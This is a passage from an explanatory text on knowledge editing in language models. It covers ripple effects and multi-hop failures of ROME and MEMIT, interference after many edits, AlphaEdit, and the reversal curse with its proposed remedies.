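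Logic doesn't fully determine which other facts must change after an edit. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", "Rome is in Italy" and "The Eiffel Tower is not in Italy" cannot all be true, but one could restore consistency by changing the second to "Rome is in France". Quine made the same point about the black bird on the lake. People who write tests for edits have to decide which background facts stay fixed, and they usually choose the ones an ordinary reader would.

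*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) introduced such a test, RippleEdits, with about 5,000 edits. If an edit gives someone a new sibling, for example, the model should also update the sibling's parents. The benchmark also checks other names for the same subject, facts that combine the edit with a second fact, and facts that should stay the same. Editing methods that changed the model's weights often failed to update the related facts. The simple method of stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, did best overall.

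Edited models often fail to use a new fact when a question needs several steps. *MQuAKE* (Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tests models on questions such as what the capital of the country a person comes from is, after an edit has changed one of the facts involved. ROME and its successor MEMIT inserted the new fact into GPT-J in more than 90 per cent of cases. But the edited model answered fewer than 10 per cent of the multi-step questions correctly, compared with roughly 40 per cent for the unedited model on the original facts.

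The location of the edit may be part of the problem. ROME changes one layer's output at the last token of a subject. If a question refers to the subject indirectly, as "the tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built", the edited key may never occur, or may occur too late for the remaining layers to use the new value. A fact in the prompt, by contrast, has its own vectors, which the model can use at each step, as it does with passages about Greg and Laura.

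The 1990 debate focused on whether networks can change one belief without changing others. These results show that a new fact can also be too isolated from the other facts the model stores, so that the model repeats it when asked directly but does not use it in inferences.

### Interference after many edits

A single edit can leave a disturbance too small for tests to detect, but the disturbances from many edits accumulate. As a rough estimate, suppose that keys with 6,400 entries point in random directions and each edit changes the weights along its own key. Two such keys typically overlap by about 0.0125, so one edit shifts another fact's value by about 1.25 per cent of the size of the edit. If the shifts are also random, the combined shift grows with the square root of the number of edits. It is typically about 40 per cent of the size of one edit after 1,000 edits, and 125 per cent after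 10,000. Real keys overlap more than random ones, which increases the interference, but C⁻¹ removes some of it.

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli measured how successive edits with ROME and MEMIT affect a model in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). At first, each edit made the model slightly worse at recalling earlier edits and at unrelated tasks. Then a single edit could suddenly ruin it. In *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), Gupta and colleagues traced some of these sudden failures to the original ROME code, which used two slightly different versions of the key in different parts of the formula. Using the same key throughout prevented these failures, but the gradual decline remained.

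AlphaEdit (Fang and colleagues, presented in 2025) limits interference by restricting the directions an edit can use. It takes the keys from a large sample of text, finds the directions in which they hardly vary, and projects every change to the weights onto those directions. If P is the projection and K₀ contains the keys to protect, then PK₀ is close to zero and

(W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀

so the protected facts keep almost the same values. This is the second change in the two-person example, extended to a whole collection of keys. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, about 99 per cent of the edited facts had the intended answer under AlphaEdit, compared with about 66 per cent under MEMIT. But the score for similar subjects was only about 68 per cent, down from about 89 per cent before any editing. The protection is therefore partial, probably because so many facts leave few directions that are really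 unused.

The high success rates also depend on an easy test. Earlier evaluations often fed the model the correct words of the answer as it went along, so one mistake could not lead to another. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct questions they had answered wrongly, then had them write out their answers without this help. Even with one edit at a time, success fell to 38.5 per cent, from roughly 96 per cent in earlier reports. With 1,000 successive edits, the methods tested failed almost completely.

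Despite these failures, ROME can change the Eiffel Tower's location and leave most similar facts alone. This is evidence against the 1990 claim that it makes no sense to single out one proposition in a network's weights. But causal independence in the weights seems to be a matter of degree, and it weakens as edits accumulate. We would expect this from superposition, because changes to overlapping directions interfere little when there are few of them and much more as they add up.

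### Learning "A is B" without "B is A"

Ordinary training, like editing, can store one fact without storing another that is logically connected to it. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed the film "A Journey Through Time". They always stated some facts with the name first and others with the description first.

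Given a description, the model produced the right name 96.7 per cent of the time if the training text had put the description first, but only 0.1 per cent of the time if it had put the name first. In the second case, the right name was no more probable than a random one. "Daphne Barrington directed the film" and "The film's director is Daphne Barrington" express the same proposition, but the model had learned to use it only in the order used in training.

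The same pattern appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than the test with invented facts, because the researchers did not control GPT-4's training data, and text that names an obscure parent first is rare.

The failure is easy to understand in a key-value memory. Let k be the key for Daphne Barrington, with length 1, and v the value for the film. The matrix W = vkᵀ stores the association, since Wk = v. Suppose the film has its own key, u, nearly perpendicular to k. Looking up the film then gives Wu = v(k·u), which is close to zero. To retrieve Daphne Barrington from the film, the matrix needs a separate term that links u to a value for her.

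A model trained only to predict the next token doesn't learn "B is A" from "A is B". Zhu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion mathematically in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the "Reversal Curse" via Training Dynamics* (2024). In the simplified models they analysed, strengthening the weights that lead from A to B did not strengthen those that lead from B to A. Ma and colleagues found the same limitation with edits in *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing* (2023). Models edited in one direction could usually recall the new fact in that direction but not in the other.

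Several remedies give the model practice in both directions. Golovneva and colleagues, in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), greatly reduced the problem by training models on ordinary text and on the same text in reverse order, with names kept intact. Kitouni and colleagues argued in *The Factorization Curse* (2024) that the cause is learning to predict words in a single fixed order, and trained models to predict missing words from whatever surrounds them. LLaDA, a 2025 language model, similarly learns by filling in masked words anywhere in a text. Its developers reported that it was better than GPT-4o at giving the previous line of a poem but worse at giving the next one.

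These remedies may store the proposition twice instead of storing it once in a form the model can use in both directions. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) traces the problem to binding. It suggests that a model represents the same person differently when the name comes first and when the model has to produce the name, so it doesn't treat the two representations as one entity. Wang and Sun also built a model that overcame the reversal curse without reversed text, by learning to predict representations of concepts instead of words.

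A network should reverse a sentence with "is" only if the sentence identifies someone rather than just describing them, since "Greg is a nurse" does not imply that any given nurse is Greg. Language models can often make this distinction when the statement is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues found that the reversal curse does not apply to facts in the prompt. For example, a model given "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" can name the film's director. The vectors for both the name and the film are then available, and attention can go from either one to the other.
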